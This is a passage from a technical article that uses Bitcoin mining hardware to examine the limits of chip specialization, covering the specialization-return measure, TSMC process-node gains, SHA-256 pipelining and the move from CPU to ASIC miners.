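# Bitcoin miners, video decoders and graphics chips as evidence on the limits of chip specialization

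## What specialization gains and how a plateau is measured

A specialized chip, or hardware accelerator, does one kind of computation, much faster or with much less energy than a general-purpose processor. Bitcoin mining machines run on such chips. Phones have small ones for decoding video, and the graphics processors in personal computers also started out as specialized chips.

Moving a task onto a specialized chip can make it thousands of times faster or more efficient. It is less clear how much later chips can improve on one that is already specialized. Designers may keep finding better ways to lay out the computation, or they may run out of ideas, in which case chips will improve only as fast as transistor manufacturing does. Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that designers had mostly run out of ideas for several well-studied tasks. Testing that claim requires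 estimating how much manufacturing alone would improve a chip, then dividing the chip's actual gain between manufacturing and design.

### From flexible chips to fixed ones

A central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, as a sequence of simple instructions such as "add these two numbers". A graphics processing unit (GPU) is also programmable, but most of its area is taken up by arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many pieces of data at once, which suits work that splits into independent parts. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has logic that engineers can rewire after manufacture, but it is slower, larger and less energy-efficient than the same circuit with fixed wiring. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has wiring fixed at manufacture and does only the job it was designed for.

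*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) compares gene sequence alignment on a CPU, a GPU, an FPGA and an ASIC. The GPU version took a day to write and was 25 times as efficient as the CPU version. The FPGA version took two months and was about four times as efficient as the GPU version. Turning the same design into an ASIC improved efficiency by another factor of 16, but it carried a high one-time engineering cost and the design could not be changed afterwards. Overall, the ASIC was about 1,600 times as efficient as the CPU.

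This ordering is approximate. A programmable chip can contain fixed-function units, which are circuits that can perform only one operation, and a GPU comes close to an ASIC on work that uses them.

### Where a general-purpose processor spends its energy

Before a CPU can add two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction from memory, decode it to determine which circuits to switch on, and bring in the numbers. A fast modern CPU also predicts which way the program will branch, starts later instructions early and reorders them to keep its circuits busy. For every instruction, these steps use far more energy than the addition itself. Dally and colleagues report that a 32-bit addition uses 63 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) at the 28 nm generation of manufacturing. The complete add instruction on an ARM A-15, a phone-class processor, uses more than 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as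 much. By their figures, a simple processor uses over 90% of its energy on this overhead, and one that reorders instructions uses over 99.9%.

Moving data also takes a lot of energy. At 14 nm, an 8-bit addition takes about 10 femtojoules. Reading 8 bits takes about 400 femtojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits and about 5,600 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip. Reading from memory on a separate chip takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as reading from the small local memory.

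An accelerator avoids most of this. It has no instructions to fetch because its program is built into the wiring, and its designers can put each piece of data beside the circuit that uses it. One step of the gene-alignment calculation takes a 14 nm Intel CPU 37 clock cycles and 81 nanojoules. Darwin, the accelerator that Dally's group built on a much older 40 nm process, does it in one cycle with 3.1 picojoules, a 26,000-fold saving in energy.

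Darwin uses 0.3 of the 3.1 picojoules for arithmetic and 2.8 to write a 4-bit result into memory. Even if its successor's arithmetic took no energy, the saving would be about a tenth. A better algorithm might write less to memory, and a newer manufacturing process would reduce the energy both steps need, but Darwin has already eliminated the instruction overhead, so its successor can't save energy there.

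Specialization also has limited room to improve on programmable chips whose instructions each do enough work. The Volta V100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017, has a matrix instruction that performs 128 arithmetic operations at once. Dally and colleagues estimate that 77% of the instruction's energy goes to the arithmetic, so a dedicated chip could save at most the other 23%. Dally was Nvidia's chief scientist and had an interest in that conclusion. The limit also covers only the core multiplication, and Dally and colleagues acknowledge that a dedicated chip might still do better at moving data.

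### Process nodes and the power limit

Chip manufacturing advances in generations called process nodes, which are named by size, such as 28 nm or 3 nm. These sizes once referred to a real dimension of the transistor but are now closer to labels. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each one switches faster or uses less energy. The process rate is the improvement that comes from newer nodes alone, without any work by the chip's designer.

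For decades the process rate was extraordinarily generous, thanks to a regularity known as Dennard scaling. The power that a switching transistor draws is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency at which it switches. Shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old length. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7, and frequency can rise by 1/0.7. Power per transistor then falls to 0.49, and so does the transistor's area, so each square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before. Designers got twice the transistors, running faster, on the same power.

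In the mid-2000s, voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size, because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. With voltage constant, twice as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, but each uses as much power as before. A chip that switched all of them at full speed would overheat, so some have to stay off or run slowly at any given moment. Engineers call that part of the chip dark silicon.

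Power limits sharply reduce the potential throughput of large chips. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the potential throughput of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm, but only about 300 times under a limit of 800 watts. Raising the power limit also helps less than it used to. By their fitted curves, doubling the power budget allows about 1.8 times as much switching for a chip from the 55–40 nm generations, but only about 1.3 times as much for the 10–5 nm generations, some of which were still to come in 2019.

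### What the foundry says each node supplies

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, states the gains customers can expect from each node over an earlier one. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* gives the gains of 7 nm over 16 nm, and a companion page covers 3 nm over 5 nm. KitGuru's *TSMC's 10nm goals* gives the targets for 10 nm over 16 nm that TSMC announced in 2015, before production. The reference site WikiChip gives the density gain from 10 to 7 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Dishes on 5nm and 3nm Process Nodes, Introduces 3DFabric Tech* gives the 5 nm figures, and the same site's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* adds a second power figure for 3 nm. Tom's Hardware also reported the 2 nm figures when production began.

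| Step | Volume production of newer node | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Implied work per joule | Logic density | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 → 10 nm | 2017 | +20% | −40% | 1.7× | 2.1× | KitGuru |
| 10 → 7 nm | 2018 | +25% | −35% | 1.5× | 1.6× | TSMC, WikiChip |
| 16 → 7 nm, direct | 2018 | +30% to +35% | −55% to −65% | 2.2–2.9× | 3× or more | TSMC, TSMC |
| 7 → 5 nm | 2020 | +15% | −30% | 1.4× | 1.8× | Tom's Hardware |
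| 5 → 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | about +20% | −30% to −34% | 1.4–1.5× | 1.6× | TSMC, Tom's Hardware |
| 3 nm (N3E) → 2 nm (N2) | 2025 | +10% to +15% | −25% to −30% | 1.3–1.4× | up to 1.2× | Tom's Hardware |

A designer can take the gain in speed, the saving in power, or part of each, but not both in full. The work-per-joule column is calculated from the power column. A chip that does the same work on 30% less power does 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much work per joule.

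The direct step from 16 to 7 nm is usually the one to use. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* describes 10 nm as a short-lived node that most customers skipped.

TSMC's 16 nm process entered volume production in 2015 and its 2 nm process in the last quarter of 2025. Over that decade, the stated gains compound to about 2 times the speed, or 6 to 9 times the work per joule, with about 10 times the logic density. Those are annual gains of roughly 7% for speed, 20–24% for efficiency and 26% for density. Density growth slowed from more than 40% a year between 16 and 7 nm to about 10% a year between 3 and 2 nm, so it is safer to compare a chip's gains with those of the process generations it moved through than with the ten-year average.

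The 2 nm node is the newest in production. Its shipments grew enough in the third quarter of 2026 to pull down TSMC's profit margin, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). The next variant, A16, was due to start mass production around the end of 2026, with the first chips about a year later, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). A full new node, A14, is due in 2028. TSMC promises that A14 will offer up to 15% more speed or 30% less power than 2 nm, and a little over 20% more density, which is about what the last step provided.

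These are a seller's figures, and they can change. In its 2018 annual report, TSMC put the power saving of 7 nm over 16 nm at 65%, but its website now lists 55%. The older figure implies 2.9 times as much work per joule and the newer one 2.2 times, a difference of nearly 30% for a single step.

Density gains also depend on what a chip contains, because logic shrinks more than other kinds of circuit. Besides logic density, TSMC quotes a "chip density", which SemiWiki explains is for a mixed design of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits. From 5 to 3 nm, logic density rose by a factor of 1.6 and chip density by a factor of only 1.3. Only a chip that is mostly logic can get close to the 1.6-fold gain.

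Dally and colleagues estimate smaller gains from recent nodes. They say that shrinking dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size has cut the energy of logic only to 0.8–0.9 of its previous level, and that the energy of moving data across a chip has hardly changed. Part of the gap between their figures and the foundry's arises because they hold the voltage constant, while a designer who doesn't need more speed can lower it. Still, the foundry's numbers look more like an upper limit than an average. The difference matters here because crediting more of a chip's improvement to manufacturing leaves less to credit to its design.

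### The specialization return

Fuchs and Wentzlaff divide the credit with a ratio that they call Chip Specialization Return, or CSR:

specialization return = total gain ÷ physical gain

The total gain is how much better a chip does its task than an earlier chip, measured in work per second, per joule or per square millimetre. The physical gain is the improvement expected from the chip's transistors alone, measured in the same unit.

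In a hypothetical example, a chip is twice as fast as its predecessor and has four times as many transistors, each as fast as before. The physical gain is 4, the total gain is 2, and the return is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. This means that each transistor contributes half as much to the chip's speed as it did in the predecessor.

Suppose, though, that the cooling system lets only half of the new transistors switch at once. Then the number of usable transistors has only doubled, so the physical gain is 2 and the return is 1. The same chip now looks well designed, so the assessment of a chip depends a good deal on how one estimates the physical gain.

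The return includes everything except the physical gain, which is divided out. Better algorithms, better software and tidier circuit layouts all raise it. So does a platform change, which is a move to a more specialized kind of chip, such as from FPGA to ASIC. The return is similar to the Solow residual in economics, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain. Both have the drawback that they also include mistakes in measuring the inputs.

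### Estimating the physical gain from datasheets

Fuchs and Wentzlaff built their estimate from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model's inputs for a chip are its process node, die area or transistor count, clock frequency and thermal design power (the heat its cooling must remove). They took the speed and energy of a single transistor at each node from published equations, and used an industry roadmap to fill in 5 nm.

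Makers of specialized chips often keep the number of transistors to themselves, so the model estimates it. A curve fitted to the datasheets gives

transistors = 4.99 billion × D^0.877, where D = area in mm² ÷ (node in nm)²

For a 100 mm² chip at 28 nm, D is about 0.13 and the estimate is about 0.8 billion transistors. At 16 nm, the same area gives about 2.2 billion. The exponent is below 1 because bigger chips are harder to fill completely. A second set of curves, used for the dark-silicon figures above, estimates how many of those transistors can switch within the power limit. Combining both estimates with the properties of a single transistor gives the chip's physical potential, which is useful only for comparing one chip with another.

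In an essay for the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that specialization is almost impossible to measure directly. Algorithms, design tools, software libraries and the choice of platform all contribute, and nobody can isolate the effect of each. The contribution of transistors is easier to measure, so they measure that and attribute the rest of the gain to specialization. They liken a raw comparison of two accelerators to timing a race without mentioning that one contestant rode a bicycle and the other drove a Lamborghini.

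Another of their reasons concerns the future. If transistors stop improving, specialization will be the only source of gains left, and its record so far is the best available guide to how large those gains can be. They expect the gains to shrink, because there are only finitely many ways to map a fixed computation onto a fixed number of transistors, and each improvement can be made only once.

### Weak points of the method

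Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted the model to CPUs and GPUs, then applied it to ASICs. Much of a CPU's area is cache memory that is idle most of the time, while nearly all of a mining chip's logic switches on every cycle. A mining chip therefore draws more power per transistor than the model predicts from CPU and GPU datasheets. If this error is the same for two successive mining chips, it cancels when they are compared as a ratio, but it does not cancel if something changed between them. For instance, the model has no input for a chip's actual supply voltage, so when designers run a new chip slowly at an unusually low voltage, the energy they save is counted as better specialization.

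The density formula is also less accurate for newer chips, because it treats node names as actual sizes. From 7 to 5 nm, it gives 1.8 times as many transistors in the same area, matching TSMC's figure. From 3 to 2 nm, it gives about 2.0 times as many, compared with TSMC's 1.2. Using it unchanged for recent chips would overstate their physical gain and make design appear to have declined when it had not. For chips after 5 nm, actual transistor counts or the foundry's stated densities are better inputs.

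The most important objection concerns parallelism. When a new node makes room for twice as many processing units, the method credits the doubling to manufacturing, but the extra units help only if the design keeps them supplied with work. Darwin has 4,096 units and gets a nearly perfect speedup of 4,034 from them. Dally and colleagues achieved this by giving every unit its own small memory, because a single shared memory would have been a bottleneck. Much of that design work would go unrecorded in a comparison between Darwin and a smaller version of itself. Fuchs and Wentzlaff partly concede the point when they remark that merely holding the return steady is hard on newer, more complex chips. A flat return therefore means that design work kept pace with the growing number of transistors but added no gain beyond theirs, which is still useful to know if transistor counts are about to stop growing.

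### What counts as a plateau

A plateau is a run of several chip generations in which the specialization return stays flat or falls, so the remaining gains come from manufacturing. "Several" and "flat" must be defined before evidence could refute a claim that a plateau exists.

Three generations is a sensible minimum for identifying a plateau. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the first GPU designs on a new node tend to score worse than the last ones on the old node and then recover, so a single dip is weak evidence. The return should count as flat unless it changes by more than the uncertainty in the physical gain. For the step from 16 to 7 nm, TSMC's own power figures allow an error of nearly 30%, so an apparent rise in the return from 1.0 to 1.2 might not be real.

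The chips must also do the same task on the same kind of platform, and gains must use the same unit throughout. A move from FPGA to ASIC would bring a gain large enough to hide the others, so measurement starts after that move. The plateau is over if later chips for the same task keep improving by clearly more than their transistors do.

A same-node comparison can test for a plateau with almost no reliance on the model. It compares two designs made on the same or nearly the same process, so any difference between them comes mostly from the design. If a task has reached its plateau, a new design should beat an old one on the same node by only a little. Small process differences can still affect the result, because foundries keep refining a node after its launch. TSMC says N4P, a later version of its 5 nm process, performs 11% better than the original.

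## How Bitcoin hashing moved from CPUs to ASICs

Bitcoin mining has the simplest history of the three, because miners still run the same calculation they ran when the currency started in January 2009. Within about four years, they moved from CPUs to graphics cards, then to FPGAs, and then to ASICs. Each move was a platform change, so the search for a plateau starts only after the move to ASICs.

### What a miner computes

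Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks, each listing a batch of new transactions. Anyone who solves a puzzle by trial and error can add the next block and collect newly created bitcoins for it. The reward fell from 50 bitcoins in 2009 to 12.5 by 2017, according to *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017). Taylor, a computer scientist, drew much of this history from the miners' own forum.

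The puzzle uses the block's header, an 80-byte summary. Courtois, Grajek and Naik (2013), in *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining*, describe its six fields:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4 | The version of the rules that the block follows |
| Previous hash | 32 | A fingerprint of the block before |
| Merkle root | 32 | A single fingerprint of all the block's transactions |
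| Timestamp | 4 | The current time in seconds |
| Target | 4 | The threshold for success, in compressed form |
| Nonce | 4 | Any number the miner likes |

The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length number that looks random. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, a US government standard with a 256-bit output. The miner hashes the header, then hashes the result, and reads the final output as a number. If the number is below the target, the miner has a valid block and broadcasts it. If not, the miner adds one to the nonce and tries again.

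Changing a single bit of the nonce changes the whole output unpredictably, so miners learn nothing from a failed attempt about which nonce to try next. Courtois and colleagues found shortcuts that somewhat reduce the computation each attempt takes, but nobody has a way to avoid making the attempts.

Every 2,016 blocks, the Bitcoin software resets the target so that miners worldwide find a block about every ten minutes. In early 2009, one attempt in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, succeeded. By October 2013, it was one in 2⁶⁰. A 4-byte nonce has only 2³² possible values, so a miner who has tried them all changes something else in the block, which gives a new Merkle root, and restarts the nonce from zero.

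Because of this adjustment, better hardware only shifts income from miners who lack it to miners who have it, without increasing the total number of bitcoins produced. Miners switch a machine off when it earns less than it costs to run. Most of that cost is electricity, so energy per hash determines how long a machine stays useful.

### Inside SHA-256

SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte chunks. It keeps a running state of eight 32-bit words, usually labelled A to H, and mixes each chunk into that state in 64 rounds.

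The rounds need one 32-bit word of input each, but a chunk holds only 16 words. The first 16 rounds use those words as they are. For each later round t, the algorithm makes a new word from earlier ones:

W(t) = σ₁(W(t−2)) + W(t−7) + σ₀(W(t−15)) + W(t−16)

Here the functions σ₀ and σ₁ combine rotated and shifted copies of a word, bit by bit. Rotating a word moves all its bits by a fixed number of places, and the bits that fall off one end return at the other. The additions are ordinary, except that they ignore any carry beyond 32 bits.

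Each round then combines the state with its input word and a fixed constant. Courtois and colleagues count about seven additions and four other operations per round. Of those four, one mixes rotated copies of A and another does the same for E. A third uses each bit of E to choose between the matching bits of F and G, and the last takes the majority value among the matching bits of A, B and C. The results supply a new A and a new E, while the other words move along one place, so the old A becomes B, the old B becomes C, and so on. After the 64th round, the algorithm adds the state from before the first round to the final state, word by word.

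An 80-byte header fills one chunk and part of a second, which the algorithm pads to full length. The second hash takes only the 32-byte result of the first as input, so it needs one chunk. An attempt therefore seems to need three passes of 64 rounds.

Miners can skip one of the three passes almost entirely. The first chunk contains the version, the previous hash and most of the Merkle root, but not the nonce, so its result is the same for every nonce. A miner computes it once and stores the 32-byte result, called the midstate. Each of the 4.3 billion attempts on that header then starts from the midstate and needs only two passes.

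Two passes take 128 rounds. Without further shortcuts, they require 1,200 additions: 896 in the rounds, 288 to make the extra input words and 16 at the end of the passes. Taylor puts the total, including rotations and bitwise functions, at a few thousand operations.

### Serial hashes and independent nonces

On any chip, the 128 rounds of a hash have to run one after another, because each round works on the state that the previous one produced. Some of the operations within a round can run side by side.

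Once a miner has the midstate, however, attempts with different nonces don't depend on each other. A thousand copies of a hashing circuit can therefore try a thousand nonces at once, giving a thousand times the throughput. This weakens the earlier objection about parallelism for mining, because keeping extra units busy takes very little design effort.

Mining also needs almost no memory. An attempt in progress takes up 96 bytes, 32 for the state and 64 for the 16 most recent input words. The round constants can be built into the chip's wiring.

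The traffic in and out of the chip is just as small. According to *AsicBoost* (Hanke, 2016), all Bitcoin ASICs run only the inner loop over the nonces, and a separate computer prepares the rest. For each header, that computer sends 44 bytes, made up of the midstate and the 12 bytes just before the nonce. The first mining ASIC made 330 million attempts a second and took 13 seconds to try every nonce, so it needed only 44 bytes of new data every 13 seconds.

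A mining chip consists almost entirely of arithmetic circuits, so any improvement to them improves the whole chip. The gene-alignment accelerator Darwin, by contrast, uses most of its energy on memory.

### CPUs, from January 2009

Miners measure speed in hashes per second, where one "hash" is a complete attempt with both rounds of hashing. 1 MH/s is a million attempts a second, and 1 GH/s is a billion. Miners usually measure energy use in joules per trillion hashes, or J/TH. A machine that draws 1 watt for each GH/s uses 1,000 J/TH.

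Bitcoin's first miners ran the software on their own computers. Taylor estimates that the difficulty at launch corresponded to about 7 million hashes per second (MH/s), the output of four to eight processor cores.

A CPU carries out each of the thousands of operations in an attempt as a separate instruction, and incurs overhead every time. Its branch prediction is of little use because the 128 rounds always run in the same order. Mining software used the CPU's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, to test several nonces together. With these instructions, a six-core Intel Core i7-990X running above its rated speed eventually reached 33 MH/s.

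Much of the progress on CPUs came from software. Bitcoin Wiki's *Non-specialized hardware comparison* collects results that miners reported for their own machines. It lists the Core i7-950 at 5.9 MH/s with Bitcoin's standard program and 18.9 MH/s with a specially written one, at the same clock speed. Under Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method, this threefold gain would count as a specialization return.

Neither Taylor nor the wiki gives the power draw of the 33 MH/s processor. Courtois and colleagues calculate that 50 four-core Intel i5 chips would draw 4,000 watts to produce 1 GH/s, or 4 million J/TH. The wiki lists a later six-core processor at 66.6 MH/s and about 190 watts, or 2.9 million J/TH. These rough figures put a well-run CPU at around 3 to 4 million J/TH.

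### GPUs, from September 2010

The first public mining program for Nvidia GPUs appeared in September 2010. A version in OpenCL, a language that also runs on AMD's GPUs, followed in October.

A GPU applies each instruction to many nonces at once, which spreads the instruction's overhead across them. Its large number of arithmetic units also makes it faster. PC Perspective's *Analysis and Conclusions* (2011) compares an Intel Core i7-2600K, which could carry out at most about 109 billion 32-bit instructions a second, with an AMD Radeon HD 6850. The AMD card had 960 units running at 775 MHz, which gives 744 billion instructions a second, nearly seven times as many.

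Hash rates varied widely between GPUs. Taylor gives 155 MH/s for Nvidia's GTX 570 and 675 MH/s for AMD's $450 Radeon HD 7970. The 7970 was a newer card, but older AMD cards also beat the GTX 570. AMD's GPUs had more arithmetic units and an instruction that performed SHA-256's choice between two words in a single step. Many AMD entries in the wiki list BFI_INT, the software option that used this instruction.

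Miners had little use for the rest of the graphics card, including its fast image memory, and many turned the memory's clock down as far as they could. One reported that this saved 30 watts at the wall socket on a card that drew about 120. The GPU still had to fetch instructions and move every intermediate result in and out of its registers, the small stores beside its arithmetic units.

Taylor puts an AMD card's power at 200 watts when he compares GPUs with FPGAs, which gives 296,000 J/TH for the 7970. The real figure is probably higher. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon HD 7970* reports 254 watts while mining, and a wiki user with three of the cards measured 850 watts at the wall for 2,050 MH/s, or about 415,000 J/TH including the rest of the computer. Even at that figure, the GPU used about a tenth of the i5's energy per hash.

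### FPGAs and the unrolled pipeline, from June 2011

In June 2011 developers released the first open-source design for mining on FPGAs. The typical FPGA design used no instructions and gave each round of SHA-256 its own circuit. Engineers call this unrolling because it replaces a loop that reuses the same hardware with a long row of circuits.

Registers between the circuits hold the state and the chunk for one clock cycle and then pass them on. Each row has 64 stages, one per round. An attempt needs two passes, so a fully unrolled pipeline has two rows, or 128 stages.

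Suppose the miner starts at nonce 0. In the first cycle, the midstate and the second chunk of the header, which contains nonce 0, enter stage 1. In the second cycle, they move to stage 2, and the same midstate enters stage 1 with nonce 1. The nonce is the fourth word of its chunk, so it first affects the state in stage 4.

After nonce 0 passes stage 64, adders add the midstate to the result, which completes the first hash. This hash becomes the chunk for the second row, which begins from SHA-256's standard starting state. Nonce 0 leaves stage 128 after 128 cycles, and the chip compares the final hash with the target. Nonce 1 comes out one cycle later, and nonce 2 one cycle after that.

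Each hash still takes 128 cycles because the rounds must run in order. But the pipeline holds 128 nonces at once, each at a different stage, so it finishes one hash every cycle.

Unrolling also simplifies the circuits. Stage 20 performs only round 20, so its constant never changes and it needs no instructions. Rotating a word by a fixed distance takes at least one instruction on a CPU, but in an unrolled circuit it takes no logic, because the designer connects the wires in a different order.

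Miners' actual speeds closely match this description. A pipeline that finishes one hash per cycle should reach 216 MH/s at 216 MHz, and miners got 215 MH/s from a single Spartan-6, a 45 nm Xilinx FPGA. Boards with four of these chips reached 860 MH/s on 39 watts, or about 45,000 J/TH. Bitcoin Wiki's *Mining hardware comparison* lists a similar board, the ModMiner Quad, at 800 MH/s and 40 watts, or 50,000 J/TH.

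Taylor writes that FPGAs were up to five times as energy-efficient as GPUs. His numbers give a ratio of 6.5 if the FPGA board draws 39 watts and 4.2 if it draws the 60 watts he mentions elsewhere, so about five times is a fair summary.

Much of an FPGA's inefficiency comes from the programmable switches between its logic blocks. Taylor notes that FPGAs handle rotations and bitwise functions well but are less good at 32-bit additions, which SHA-256 uses heavily. The four-chip board cost $1,060, or about $1,230 per GH/s, compared with about $670 per GH/s for the 7970. An FPGA miner needed a year or two of lower electricity bills to make up the difference, but ASICs arrived before most had that long.

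### The first ASICs, January 2013

Three companies raced to build the first mining ASIC. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that had sold FPGA miners, announced its machines first and began taking orders in June 2012. Its chip used a 65 nm process and had 16 double-SHA-256 pipelines. Taylor estimates that the chip's masks, the patterned plates a foundry needs before it can make any chips, cost about $500,000.

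Three founders in China started ASICMiner in July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier. They raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. That would not have paid for a set of 65 nm masks, and ASICMiner used a 130 nm process, which was already more than a decade old. Avalon, also in China, chose 110 nm. Its chip had a single pipeline on a 4 mm by 4 mm die, and each machine contained 300 chips.

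The chips made on older processes were ready first. ASICMiner showed its packaged chip on 28 December 2012 and had boards of 64 chips by the end of January. On 30 January 2013, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik received an Avalon machine and became the first customer to own an ASIC miner. Butterfly Labs had planned to ship in November 2012, but its chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every product and took most of 2013 to deliver its backlog.

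ASICMiner's chip ran at 330 MH/s on 2.5 watts, or about 7,600 J/TH. It finished one hash per cycle, as the FPGA pipelines had, but without the programmable switches and logic blocks and the energy they used. Avalon's machine ran at 66 GH/s on 600 watts, or 9,100 J/TH. Butterfly Labs' smallest machine ran at 4.5 GH/s on about 30 watts, or 6,700 J/TH, which was only slightly better than ASICMiner's chip even though its process was two generations newer.

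That comparison suggests how much room for improvement these first chips left. Their designers had based them loosely on FPGA miners and wanted a working chip as soon as possible. Any ASIC would easily beat the hardware then in use, so releasing one a few months earlier was worth more than improving it. Companies worked hard on the circuits themselves only when ASICs had to compete with other ASICs.

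The network's total hash rate rose immediately. Courtois and colleagues report that it went from about 60 trillion hashes a second in April 2013 to 3,000 trillion in October, a fiftyfold increase. Mining difficulty rose with it, and miners using GPUs, then those using FPGAs, could no longer cover their electricity bills.

### What each move saved

The figures for the i5 in this table come from Courtois and colleagues, and the other speeds and power draws come from Taylor.

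| Platform | In use from | Example | Process node | Hash rate | Power | Energy per trillion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X, six cores | 32 nm | 33 MH/s | unknown | unknown |
| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i5, four cores | not specified | 20 MH/s | 80 W | 4,000,000 J |
| GPU | September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 28 nm | 675 MH/s | 200 W | 296,000 J |
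| FPGA | June 2011 | Board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 | 45 nm | 860 MH/s | 39 W | 45,000 J |
| ASIC | January 2013 | ASICMiner chip | 130 nm | 330 MH/s | 2.5 W | 7,600 J |

Energy per hash fell by a factor of about 14 from the i5 to the GPU, then by a factor of 6.5 with the FPGA and 6 with the ASIC. The i5 therefore used about 530 times as much energy per hash as the ASIC. The four dates mark when each platform came into use, but the examples are mostly later and better machines. The 7970 GPU, for instance, came out after the first FPGA miners.

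ASICMiner's chip was about half as fast as the 7970 but used about one-fortieth of the energy per hash, even though it was made on a 130 nm process and the GPU on a 28 nm one. The GPU's process was four generations newer and, by Fuchs and Wentzlaff's density curve, fits about 15 times as many transistors into the same area. Removing the parts of the GPU that did no hashing saved more energy per hash than those four generations of manufacturing progress did.

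The factor of 40 therefore understates the gain from specialization, because part of that gain offset the disadvantage of the old process. Comparing chips made at the same node gives a better measure. HashFast, an American start-up, brought out a 28 nm ASIC miner soon after October 2013, and the wiki lists it at 400 GH/s and 440 watts, or 1,100 J/TH. That is about 1/270 of the energy per hash that the 28 nm GPU used. HashFast's designers could also draw on experience with the first ASICs, so the change of platform doesn't account for the whole improvement, but it must account for most of it.

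Taylor writes that the 16 nm miners of 2017 were 100 times as energy-efficient as the first 130 nm ASICs and 8,000 times as efficient as GPU miners. The second figure needs care, because if the first ASICs were 40 times as efficient as a GPU, the 2017 miners would be 4,000 times as efficient as a GPU.

The difference seems to come from the choice of GPU, which Taylor doesn't name for the 8,000-fold figure. The 16 nm miners used about 70 J/TH, an improvement of about 4,200 times over the 7970 at 200 watts. The Radeon HD 5850, an older AMD card, did 264 MH/s on 151 watts according to the wiki, or 572,000 J/TH, which makes the improvement over that card about 8,200 times. The 8,000-fold figure is therefore probably right for an older GPU, but it can't be combined with the 40-fold figure, which refers to the 7970.

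## What Bitcoin ASIC designers could still improve

The first mining ASICs had already eliminated instructions, programmable switches and nearly all memory traffic, which left the energy of the hashing circuits themselves. A pipeline that finishes one hash per clock cycle makes f hashes a second. Dividing the power formula P = C × V² × f by f therefore gives the energy of one hash:

E ≈ C × V²

Here C is all the capacitance that switches during a hash, and V is the supply voltage. Better circuits and shorter algorithms reduce C. Lowering V reduces energy more than proportionally, because the formula squares V. Designers can also reduce the losses outside the chip, in power conversion and cooling.

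### Adders and registers

Most of the work in a SHA-256 round is addition. Adding two 32-bit numbers is slow because a carry from the lowest bit may have to travel through all the others. Carry-save adders avoid most of that delay by turning three numbers into two without moving any carry along the word. A round can chain several of them and propagate the carries only at the end. *Faster SHA-256 ASICs using carry reduced adders* (2015), a Bitslog post by the Bitcoin developer Sergio Lerner, starts from a standard design with eight carry-save adders and three full adders per round, so a complete attempt takes 384 full additions.

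Vilim, Duwe and Kumar (2016), in *Approximate Bitcoin Mining*, simulated a 65 nm hashing core with several kinds of full adder. Replacing the simplest adder with the fastest made the core 2.6 times as fast and only 11% larger, but barely changed the energy used per clock cycle. Multiplying their power figures by the length of a cycle gives 32 to 34 picojoules for every adder they tried. A faster adder lets a chip compute more hashes per second, but it saves energy only indirectly, by letting the chip maintain the same speed at a lower voltage.

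Registers left more room for improvement. A pipeline normally stores its bits in flip-flops, each made of two simpler circuits called latches. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC* (2022) describes a 7 nm mining chip in which Intel replaced every flip-flop in the hashing circuits with latches that open in three alternating phases. This cut the power used by the registers and clock by up to half. Intel also split the circuit that makes the extra input words into two copies running at half speed, which improved efficiency by 10%. Intel (2022) also lists a "look-ahead" version of the round circuit, which reduces the capacitance that switches.

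With all of these techniques, Intel's machine used 55 J/TH. In Intel's own comparison, BitFury's Clarke used 56 and Canaan's Avalon A9 used 58, so the techniques brought Intel about level with its competitors. The gains are also hard to repeat, because once a designer has replaced the flip-flops with latches, any further gain has to come from another idea.

### Rolled cores and BitFury's 55 nm chip

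Most mining ASICs kept the unrolled pipeline of the FPGA miners, with a separate circuit for each round. A "rolled" core has one round circuit and runs the data through it 64 times per pass. It is far smaller, so many more fit on a chip, but it needs a new constant on every cycle and extra switches to load new work. The arithmetic per hash is the same, so the advantage is that the designer has only one small block to perfect.

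BitFury's 55 nm chip, released in mid-2013, used rolled cores. Its designer, Valery Nebesny, also made it "full custom". Software assembles most chips from a library of ready-made gates called standard cells. In a full-custom chip, engineers draw the transistors and wires themselves, so they can make each transistor no bigger than it needs to be and keep the wires short. Both reduce C. The labour is expensive, but a mining chip contains thousands of copies of the same block, and every copy benefits from the improvement.

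Taylor gives the chip's consumption as 0.8 watts per GH/s, or 800 J/TH. A few months later, HashFast and CoinTerra released miners with 28 nm chips that used more than 1,100 J/TH, almost 40% more energy per hash, even though their process was two nodes newer.

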